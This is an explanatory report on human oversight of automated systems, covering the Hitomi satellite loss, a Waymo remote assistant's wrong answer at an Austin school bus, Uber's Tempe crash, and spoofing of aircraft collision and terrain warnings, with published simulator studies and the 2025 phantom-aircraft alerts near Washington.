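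A second reviewer could easily have missed Hitomi's error. Someone who compared the numbers in the two programs would have found that they matched, including the minus signs, and approved them. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed to know the sign rule or calculate the thrusters' response separately. A memory address is easier to check, as long as the reviewer looks it up in the original documentation instead of a colleague's draft.

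To read back stored values, controllers have the spacecraft send its memory contents to the ground for comparison. This alone could not have exposed Hitomi's mistake, because the satellite had stored exactly what the operators meant to send. The method suited Mars Global Surveyor much better. A full memory readout had revealed the original small mismatch, and another after the June correction would have given engineers almost five months to repair the damage. For commands that would otherwise take effect immediately, readback helps only if the spacecraft holds them until controllers confirm them.

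The last safeguard, for when the others fail, is a safe mode whose settings are tested and protected from untested changes. If Hitomi's safe mode had used thruster settings tested before launch, the thrusters might have been less accurate with the boom extended, but they would have pushed the right way. On Mars Global Surveyor, a protected antenna direction would have let controllers see the emergency, although the battery would still have overheated at first. Designers have to update safe-mode settings occasionally because fuel runs down and equipment ages, but they can keep the old settings as a fallback until the new ones have passed a test.

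All six are aimed at honest mistakes, and an attacker who controls the console may be able to bypass the ones that run on it.

### What JAXA changed

JAXA announced four management reforms. Different people must now serve as project manager and lead scientist, and core project staff must work on the project full-time. Contracts must set out who is responsible for what, including during operations. Teams must document important changes and keep quality records. The fourth reform strengthened independent reviews and made independent software verification mandatory.

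The minutes of Japan's Space Science and Exploration Subcommittee (2016) record JAXA's view that clear roles and documentation mattered most, because no review had covered the whole system and a single project manager could not see all of it. A committee member asked whether clearer contracts would raise manufacturers' costs and so affect other projects. The reply was that JAXA would consult the manufacturers and try to maintain quality without raising costs.

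These reforms address real weaknesses, but they would not guarantee that someone catches a sign error. Three technical rules that JAXA applied to its other spacecraft bear more directly on the accident. Software must not ignore a star tracker for long periods when its readings disagree with the calculated attitude. If star-tracker data is unavailable, the spacecraft must use actual measurements, such as sun-sensor readings or the power from its solar panels, to decide when to enter safe mode. Operators should upload only parameters that engineers verified before launch, or test new ones on a simulator first.

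JAXA then checked its other projects against these rules. Its Mercury orbiter would not begin critical operations until eight years after launch, so the agency planned a detailed review of how the team would run them. For a low-altitude test satellite, engineers were developing software to find the Sun from the output of the solar panels, so that the software would still work if the attitude estimate was wrong.

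## The Waymo remote assistant who gave a wrong answer about a school bus

A driverless car can ask a person for a fact and act on the answer within seconds, whereas the wrong settings that Hitomi's operators uploaded took effect four weeks later. On 12 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, but hit nobody.

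### What happened on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), relies partly on video of the scene. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stood in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided road. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms (hinged signs on the driver's side) were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

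Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed on the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally.

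The other cars may have influenced the assistant, since a person who sees traffic passing a bus could easily assume its signals are off. This is speculation, because the NTSB has not reported what was on the assistant's screen. The NTSB also has not determined a probable cause. The car moved after the assistant answered, but the preliminary report does not establish that the answer caused it to move.

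The assistant may have misjudged a clear picture, clicked the wrong button, or received a picture in which the signals were hard to see. If the picture was poor, the wrong answer was arguably due at least partly to the console.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant gives a self-driving car information or advice while the car's software does the driving, unlike a remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Much of the public detail about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven self-driving companies in February 2026.

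Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers in his own letter to Markey because they follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's assistants don't watch any particular car. They usually answer a request within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for one from another car.

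Companies give their remote assistants different powers. Motional's cars stop and propose a plan, which an assistant can approve or replace, so Motional has a true approval step. Tesla's assistants can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

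A remote assistant who cannot control the brakes may still decide whether the car moves. The Austin car appears to have had a human in the loop for its question about the school bus. This is not how most requests work, according to Waymo's letter. The cars keep working on the problem while they wait, and they resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

### How a yes-or-no question hands over the decision

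The Austin car had stopped, so its software presumably had some evidence that the signals were on. Its sensors had tracked the bus during the approach. The assistant joined partway through, saw only what the car transmitted, and had to answer in one word.

The question also had two parts. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. In the last case, the answer should have barely reduced the car's uncertainty.

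A made-up example shows the risk of treating such an answer as fact. Suppose the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer this question wrongly 2% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, giving about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1%, so it should wait and ask someone else.

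A second "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4% only if the two assistants' errors were independent, which is unlikely if both see the same poor picture. The NTSB has not reported how Waymo's software combined the answer with its own evidence. If the answer replaced that evidence, the assistant made the decision despite having the poorer view. This would be the reverse of the pilots' mistake in the engine-fire experiment, with a machine relying too heavily on a person.

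### Whether the cars reject unsafe advice

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this.

Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed taking a path suggested by an assistant because a cyclist was about to cross. Waymo says it tests this ability to check advice in every software release. In the example, the car could check the suggestion because its own sensors showed the cyclist. A false answer to a factual question is harder for the car to reject, because unclear evidence from its own sensors may be the reason it asked.

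A check for obstacles would also miss much of the danger of passing a school bus, because the road may be clear when the car sets off and a child may then step out from in front of the bus. Waymo argued in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over earlier violations, that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Even if they could, that ability would not have kept the Austin car stationary.

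The companies' claim may therefore be true for paths that would cause a collision but not for wrong answers about a bus's signals. If the car moved because of the answer, this one incident disproves the broad claim, though it doesn't show how often cars follow bad advice. A company could measure that by giving its cars wrong answers in simulation, then publish how many they rejected.

Waymo's letter offers less than that. It cites an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined training and compliance with an industry guideline. Citing confidentiality, Waymo declined to describe any crashes or near-misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo sent the letter five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB published its account.

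### Latency, licences and staffing

Markey's report found large differences in latency, the time a message takes to travel between a car and an assistant. The table combines the report's figures with the locations given in the companies' letters.

| Company | One-way latency | Where assistants work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Michigan |
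| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for overseas ones | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | United States |

At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. That distance matters when someone is steering remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. According to the report, no research or federal standard has set an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

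Latency probably did not cause the wrong answer in Austin. The assistant was in Michigan, so the longer delay for Waymo's overseas assistants did not apply. The car was stationary, and the bus's signals stayed on throughout. A picture half a second old might have shown the flashing lights between flashes, but it would still have shown the stop arms extended.

Another question in the report is whether the assistant held a US driver's licence. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company requires a local licence instead, and Markey considers this an unprecedented risk. A US licence could matter for questions about American road rules. But the question the assistant answered was about what the bus was doing, and because Waymo requires all its assistants to be licensed, one in Michigan very probably had a US licence.

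Waymo treats its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough information to estimate it. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Assistants only answer requests, and some of the fleet will be parked or charging, so no assistant is watching 43 cars.

The workload is easier to judge per ride. With 70 people on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of staff time a week, which is at most about 106 seconds of human attention for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. The real figure must be lower, because assistants spend time waiting and some of the 70 handle collisions and emergency services.

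An average also obscures surges in requests for help. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put the traffic lights out. If hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once, staffing that is ample on an ordinary day may be far too low.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo argued that a count of requests would reveal little about its cars, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and that detailed figures would help competitors. The first argument is reasonable, but Waymo could instead publish how often an answer changed what a car did and how often such answers were wrong. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how common errors like the one in Austin are.

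Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance. He also announced plans for legislation on remote assistants' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules would be most relevant to the Austin incident, since location, qualifications and latency probably had little to do with it.

### The separate fault in Waymo's software

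Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the assistant's mistake, and the company attributed those violations to software. According to its recall report, the cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and as a result a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

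NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one such violation in Atlanta on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, near children getting off. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. It filed the recall in December, when it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

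The violations continued, and in November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district said Waymo had refused. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

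To a bystander, the January incident would have looked like the software fault, because in both cases a car stopped and then drove on too soon. But the recalled software made the error by itself, while in Austin a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. The November update could not correct that answer, though better software might not have acted on it. Only the cars' records can separate the two problems, because a count of citations includes both.

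Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that Waymo performed better around school buses than human drivers. The safety engineer Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Neither published the number of violations per encounter for both groups, which would settle the disagreement. Waymo often cites its low rate of serious crashes, but that rate can't settle it, because a car can illegally pass school buses many times before a child steps into its path.

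In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

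NHTSA has not found that the update failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so most of the incidents could fall in a longer period afterwards even if they had become less frequent. NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents, which should show whether other assistants gave wrong answers.

### Uber's supervisor in Tempe

A supervisor inside the car has a much better view, but may not be looking. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The supervisor in the driver's seat, a human on the loop, could steer and brake.

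The NTSB found in 2019 that the supervisor had been looking at her phone. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so it depended heavily on the supervisor. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors.

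Uber's arrangement required a person to watch continuously, which Bainbridge had warned people cannot keep up. Waymo avoids this by calling on assistants only when a car requests help, but the assistant then has to understand an unfamiliar scene in seconds. Putting the Austin assistant in the car would have given them a better view of the bus, but they would then have had trouble staying attentive over a long shift.

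### Security of remote operation

An attacker who could impersonate an assistant might cause the same kind of error on purpose. In their letters, the companies describe substantial protections against this. Waymo encrypts its connections, has cars and support systems authenticate each other, and limits each account to the tasks its user is certified for. May Mobility's system blocks expired and unauthorised commands. Aurora and several others say their assistants cannot steer or brake, so an intruder on the assistance system should not be able to either.

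These measures protect the connection, but an encrypted message from a properly logged-in assistant can still contain a wrong answer. An intruder who took over the assistant's computer, or a malicious insider, could send the same "No" that the assistant in Michigan sent. An attacker could also alter the picture to mislead an honest assistant. Since assistants switch between cars, one compromised console could affect many vehicles in a shift.

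Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, found a similar imbalance in four-legged robots. Protections for their communication links were already deployed, while defences against attacks on operators and on the robots' perception were largely experimental. The survey's findings on timing do not apply to self-driving cars, because walking robots fall over if commands arrive late. The gap in operator defences is more likely to apply, because cars also depend on people judging transmitted images.

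An attacker could instead jam the connection. Most of the companies say their vehicles come to a safe stop when they lose contact, which protects people nearby but would let the attacker strand cars across a city.

### Better questions and safer defaults

The simplest change would be to ask the assistant for observations and let the software apply the law. The console could display "Is a stop arm extended?" and "Are red lights flashing?", each with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". An assistant with a poor view would no longer have to guess, and a single wrong click would be less likely to release the car. But more questions take longer to answer, and Waymo judges its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests. The companies would need to test whether the extra questions reduce errors when assistants are busy.

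The car could also show its evidence, such as a close-up of the stop arm and its confidence that the arm is extended. Zoox lets its assistants see what the car detects and plans to do. Seeing the car's evidence might have alerted the Austin assistant to a disagreement with the software, but it could also lead assistants to agree with the software when it is wrong. A sensible compromise is to ask assistants what they see before showing them the car's estimate, and to warn them if the two conflict.

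If they do conflict, the car should stay stopped until someone resolves the disagreement. The companies already apply this principle to lost connections, and Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no assistant responds. Waiting at a school bus would usually delay the car by only a minute or two, until the bus retracts its stop arms and leaves. A rule that the car must never pass while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm would protect against both a mistaken assistant and an intruder at the console.

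Such a rule would be less suitable if it applied to every kind of obstacle. Cars that wait whenever they are unsure can block ambulances and other traffic, and Waymo's recalled software failed while trying to avoid such blockages. Even with a rule only for school buses, the sensors might misidentify a damaged or parked bus as one that was loading, so the car would eventually need a second assistant with a different camera view.

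Koopman suggested using the online apps that track school buses to keep Waymo's cars away from the buses. The tracking data would be an independent check, but it may be late or incomplete. A car could therefore use it as a reason to stay stopped or take another street, but never as permission to pass.

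## False collision and terrain warnings in the cockpit

Airliners rely on several radio signals that, unlike the connection to Waymo's remote assistants, are not encrypted. Their warning systems cannot check who sent a signal, so an attacker with the right transmitter can make a false aircraft appear on a pilot's display without breaking into any computer on board. The console then shows false information even though all of its parts work. Military transmitters aimed at someone else, or a simple fault, can cause similar false warnings, and the crew often cannot tell the cause.

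### What the three systems show a pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which automatically reply with their altitude, and calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes. TCAS gives a "traffic advisory" if it predicts a possible collision in 20 to 48 seconds, and a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", at 15 to 35 seconds (Wise, 2025, *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?*).

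Pilots must obey a resolution advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate complementary manoeuvres, so a pilot who stops to think or does something else may fly into the other aircraft.

The ground proximity warning system warns pilots when they are about to hit terrain. It uses a radio altimeter, which bounces radio pulses off the ground and measures height from the echo. If the ground is approaching too fast, the pilots hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up". Newer versions also use satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on a stored map, so they can warn of a mountain ahead.

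The instrument landing system guides aircraft to a runway and is especially useful in cloud. One pair of radio beams marks the centreline and another, the glideslope, marks the descent path, usually at 3°. The cockpit display shows whether the aircraft is above or below that path, but no alarm sounds if the path itself is wrong.

None of these systems can verify who sent the signals it receives. If a transmitter on the ground sends replies in the right format at the right time, TCAS treats it as an aircraft. Engineers designed the systems to cope with random failures, and few people at the time could build a transmitter that faked the signals convincingly. Software-defined radios, which can imitate many kinds of signal, have since made such transmitters much cheaper.

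### Thirty pilots under attack in a simulator

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how pilots respond to attacks that trigger false collision and terrain warnings. It estimated that the equipment would cost an attacker less than $15,000, although the attacks also require custom software and, for the terrain alarm, antennas under the approach path.

The researchers recruited 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator, making one practice flight of about 30 minutes and then three flights, each with a different attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

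In the terrain attack, "pull up" sounded at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham. Twenty pilots abandoned the landing, most of them within 100 feet of the alarm, and many described their reaction as automatic. The other ten landed. Seven of them had judged the alarm false, and five said good weather made them confident enough to ignore it.

The alarm sounded again when the first twenty made their second approach. Only one abandoned the landing, while eight landed anyway and eleven switched the system off. One false alarm had reduced the share of pilots who obeyed from two-thirds to one in twenty. They had good reason to ignore the second alarm, since the ground was fairly flat and they had just flown over it. The pilot who had abandoned the second landing switched the system off on the third approach, making twelve in all, though another passage in the paper implies eighteen.

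The collision attack sent up to ten false aircraft towards each pilot. All but one pilot followed every resolution advisory while TCAS was in its normal mode. Pilots received an average of 4.5 advisories before switching to a mode that announces traffic but gives no instructions. By the end, 15 pilots had TCAS in that mode and 11 had turned it off. Of the four who kept it fully on, three thought the alerts were false but considered it too risky to lose the instructions, and the fourth didn't know that the simulator allowed the change.

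Six pilots also took their own avoiding action, such as climbing above their planned altitude, which could have brought them close to real aircraft. Two returned to the departure airport, although the paper's discussion of costs gives four.

In the glideslope attack, a false beam led to a point about 2 km beyond the correct touchdown zone. On a 3° path, this put the aircraft about 107 metres too high (2,050 m × tan 3°). Many pilots noticed the error only when they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an approach is too high or too low. Twenty-six abandoned the landing, at an average height of 930 feet, and four corrected their height by eye and landed.

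| Pilots out of 30 who | Terrain alarm | Collision alerts | Glideslope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt at least some distrust of the system | 29 | 29 | 23 |
| Thought the attack made the aircraft less safe | 14 | 28 | 19 |
| Would respond the same way in a real aircraft | 27 | 30 | 28 |

The fuel costs were small. At 2019 prices, a missed approach in a Boeing 737-800 burns about $77 of extra fuel, and the second approach burns another $139. Diverting to another airport can cost an airline £10,000 to £80,000. The loss of protection is harder to quantify, because switching off a warning system does harm only if a real aircraft or hillside is in the way. The simulated flights included no such hazards, so the study doesn't show how often pilots would have missed one.

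Smith and colleagues argued that pilots who expect an attack are more alert and therefore respond as well as can be expected. That is plausible for the glideslope, where the pilots had to notice that something was wrong. But expecting an attack also makes it easier to dismiss an alarm that sounds genuine, so fewer pilots may land during a terrain warning in real flight than did in the study. Three of those who landed said they would have gone around in a real aircraft.

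All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order, so suspicion from one flight may have carried over to the next. They had no second pilot to help diagnose problems. Twenty-six of the 30 said the simulator's limitations had restricted them at least somewhat.

### Why obeying a doubtful alert may still be right

Pilots in the engine-fire experiment trusted a warning too readily, but repeated false warnings can make pilots trust warnings too little. Suppose an airline's crews receive ten collision alerts in a year, two real and eight false. If a crew knows nothing else about an alert, the alert has a 20% chance of being real. If an attacker then causes another 190 false alerts, only two of the 200 are real, and the chance falls to 1%.

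The attacker has not removed either of the two real conflicts, so the crews are in as much danger from real aircraft as before. Obeying every alert would still prevent both collisions, assuming the manoeuvres work, but the crews would now make 198 unnecessary manoeuvres instead of eight.

Whether a crew should obey a collision warning depends on how likely a collision is, how bad it would be and how much harm the avoiding manoeuvre would do. Obeying a warning with a 20% chance of being true is justified if a collision would be more than five times as bad as the manoeuvre, and that threshold rises to 100 times when the chance is 1%. A collision between two airliners could kill hundreds of people, while a needless climb usually burns some fuel and frightens the passengers, so a crew should obey a warning even if it is 99% likely to be false.

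However, a sudden climb or descent in response to an alert can injure people who are not wearing seat belts and set off alerts in other aircraft. If one manoeuvre in 10,000 caused an accident as bad as a collision, obeying would be the wrong choice once fewer than one alert in 10,000 was real. In this example, the attacker would need to cause nearly 20,000 false alerts to reach that point.

Some pilots in the study said they normally got at most one resolution advisory a year, so a fifth within half an hour was a strong sign that something was wrong with the system. If controllers also see nothing on radar, the crew has good reason to doubt the next alert. But if the crew has switched TCAS off, they won't hear an alert that they might have decided to obey after looking outside.

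### Terrain warnings from false satellite signals

Outside the simulator, the most common attacks on cockpit data involve satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position. Jamming is usually easier for crews to deal with, because the aircraft can fall back on other navigation equipment. Spoofed data, by contrast, is wrong "but still considered valid" by the aircraft, according to a speaker quoted by the NBAA (2024), a US business aviation association.

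A terrain warning system that receives a false position may sound an alarm because its map shows a mountain there. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt) reports such warnings on flights near the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and the Middle East, including the region affected by the Iran war.

The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that the number of flights exposed to spoofing rose from a few dozen a day in February 2024 to more than 1,100 a day in August. Most of these flights may not have had a false terrain warning, because spoofing can also affect clocks, displays and the flight path.

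OPSGROUP, a membership organisation that includes pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers, formed a working group on GPS spoofing that year. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes the group's conclusion that the greatest safety concern was the terrain warning system, which may not work correctly even after the true satellite signal returns. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* describes false alerts as "now routine", sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing, and reports that many crews were inhibiting the system because of them.

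The delay makes these alerts more dangerous. A crew can safely dismiss a terrain warning at an airliner's usual cruising altitude, because no mountain is that high. Hours later, the same aircraft may be descending through cloud towards an airport surrounded by hills. A crew that has heard several false warnings on the way may hesitate over a real one, or may have switched the system off and forgotten to turn it back on.

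Opinions differ on how serious the risk is. RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024) reports that 70% of the 2,000 flight crew polled rated their concern about safety as very high or extreme, though people worried about spoofing may have been more likely to answer. Aviation-safety officials told the Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights but had not posed major safety risks. Both groups could be right, since a weakened safety system can go unnoticed for years until a crew needs it.

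Spoofing aimed at other targets may affect passing airliners by accident. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* reports that state-owned transmitters, which armed forces use against drones, are powerful enough for their signals to spill over large areas. Some false terrain alarms have had causes other than spoofing. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) cites a series of unexplained alarms near one airport that turned out to come from a nearby military radar.

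### The 2025 advisory on TCAS

*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes real hardware that could also deceive TCAS into issuing false resolution advisories. Wise reports that it worked against a mocked-up TCAS from up to 2.6 miles away, whereas an earlier proposal required the attacker to be within about a mile of an aircraft preparing to land.

On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about two flaws that these researchers had reported. In the first, an attacker transmits false location data to make fake aircraft appear on the display, which may trigger resolution advisories. In the second, an attacker impersonates a ground station and sets TCAS to its lowest sensitivity, which turns resolution advisories off. The second could be worse for a crew unaware of it, because they would take the lack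 of advisories to mean that no aircraft was close.

CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* recommends fixing the second flaw by installing a newer transponder or upgrading to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. It offers no fix for the fake aircraft. CISA knew of no public case of anyone exploiting either flaw, and it considered such attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions.

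ACAS X is also vulnerable to fake aircraft. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes a simulation that fed real flight paths into the standard ACAS X software. The attacks moved aircraft an average of 590 feet from their original paths. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), they triggered alerts in about 44% of the simulated encounters and in nearly 79% of those between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. These figures are for attempts by a capable attacker within range, so they don't indicate how likely an ordinary flight is to receive a false alert.

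TCAS can also produce false alerts by accident, so an isolated false alert is weak evidence of an attack. According to the survey, FAA guidance acknowledges that an aircraft can briefly track itself as a threat, and reflections from buildings can have a similar effect.

### Phantom aircraft near Washington

On the morning of 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport began receiving collision alerts about aircraft that weren't there. They had reason to take the alerts seriously, because an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the airport in January, killing 67 people.

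*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto et al., 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and data that the aircraft broadcast. Over about three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories and another two received only traffic advisories. The resolution advisories were instructions to descend, and two of the crews reported receiving them at only about 1,200 feet. Neither the pilots nor the control tower could see another aircraft, and three crews abandoned their landings.

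The explanation with the most official support is that government equipment caused the warnings. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing counter-drone technology on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses. He said they had done so despite a warning from the FAA (Fortune, 2025). FlightGlobal reports that when Cruz asked the FAA's acting head whether his account was correct, the acting head replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct."

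In an April letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), two senior Democrats gave more detail from an FAA briefing. The FAA had traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The system had been running outside the limits agreed with the FAA, and the Secret Service had not told the FAA it was switching the system on. The letter lists ten resolution advisories, but that count covers the whole first week of March.

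The Navy told Wise it was not involved. The Secret Service denied testing any drone system, and later said it was reviewing the event to make sure its systems did not interfere with air traffic. The FAA told Wise it had found the source and corrected it.

Longo and colleagues argue that the evidence is consistent with a deliberate attack. The false aircraft appeared to have an older type of transponder, and 106 of the 110 alert messages gave its altitude as exactly 2,300 feet. The researchers tested this kind of attack on real transponders and made a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than it should have.

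This is good evidence that a transmitter was producing signals that TCAS accepted as replies from an aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about anyone's intentions, because a badly planned test of government equipment could have produced the same signals. Ryan Gerdes, a security researcher at Virginia Tech, doubted the counter-drone explanation because drones don't usually carry TCAS. That is a fair reason to question what the equipment was for, but it isn't evidence of a hostile attacker. Secret Service equipment is the most likely cause because the FAA traced the source.

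Whatever its purpose, the equipment affected at least eight airliners in one morning, which weakens CISA's assurance that such false alerts are unlikely outside a laboratory. It may also have affected crews' trust in the alerts. *DC False Alerts* (Shieff, 2025) reported soon afterwards that every crew had followed the correct procedure, but Longo later told Wise that one crew had ignored its resolution advisory.

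Wise also reports that in December 2024, aircraft approaching New York's JFK airport received resolution advisories with no traffic in sight. He does not identify a cause.

### Crew procedures and cross-checks

The quickest response is to give crews a procedure, since this requires no new equipment. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) lists signs of jamming, which often comes before spoofing, and steps for protecting the aircraft's clock and navigation. It also advises crews, if their procedures allow it, to inhibit the terrain system's look-ahead function to prevent false alerts at cruising altitude. Warnings that depend on the radio altimeter remain available, but the altimeter measures height above the ground below, so they may give little notice of a steep mountain ahead.

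Crews have less guidance on false collision alerts. Pilots in the simulator study said they had no checklist for them, which helps explain why their responses varied so much. A checklist could let a crew switch to traffic-only mode after several alerts if radar shows no traffic and the crew can see clearly that none is there, then require them to restore full alerts once they leave the area. However, an attacker who knew the rule could cause just enough false alerts to make the crew switch modes.

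Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for cyber attacks would be valuable. Some also warned that it could teach pilots to ignore systems they should trust. Trainers could reduce this risk by mixing real threats with false ones, so that pilots practise telling them apart instead of learning to assume that strange alarms are fake.

Pilots can also check a warning by comparing the glideslope with the runway lights or the height printed on the approach chart, or by asking a controller whether radar shows another aircraft. But a resolution advisory leaves no time to ask a controller, and pilots can't use the lights in thick fog, when they need the glideslope most.

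The second source must also be independent of the attacker. After abandoning the false glideslope, nine pilots in the study switched to an approach based on satellite navigation. That worked in the simulator, but near a conflict zone the satellite signal could be false too.

### Authentication and marking bad data

Authentication would address the underlying weakness by letting an aircraft reject signals from unknown senders. For the position reports that aircraft broadcast to each other and to controllers, *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) divides the proposed defences into cryptographic authentication and detection of altered messages. Detection can work with existing transmitters, but it makes mistakes and takes time. One detector in the study took 2.1 seconds and was less accurate than a slower alternative.

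Authentication is difficult mainly because nearly every aircraft would have to support it at once. If TCAS ignored unsigned replies, it would also ignore real aircraft with old transponders, and failing to warn of a real collision is worse than a false alert. But as long as TCAS accepts unsigned replies, an attacker can imitate an old transponder, as the transmitter near Washington apparently did. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so a genuine aircraft with a spoofed satellite receiver would still sign a false position.

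Authentication doesn't suit the radio altimeter either, because its signal simply reflects off the ground, where nothing can add a cryptographic signature. Designers could instead vary the outgoing pulses unpredictably so that an attacker couldn't prepare a matching echo, but airlines would need new altimeters.

The aircraft could also mark suspicious data as unreliable. If the satellite position jumps 100 km in a second while the inertial system, which tracks movement with onboard sensors, shows steady flight, the software could reject the satellite position and tell the crew that look-ahead terrain warnings are unavailable. Without that message, the crew could take the silence to mean that no terrain is ahead. The stall warning on Air France 447 created a similar risk when it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

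A spoofer could avoid this check by shifting the position slowly, because inertial systems also drift and the software has to allow for small differences. An attacker who only wanted to remove the protection could make the false signals obvious, so that the aircraft switched off its own terrain map. Marking bad data would still help near conflict zones, where much of the spoofing is not aimed at airliners and so is not designed to evade their checks.

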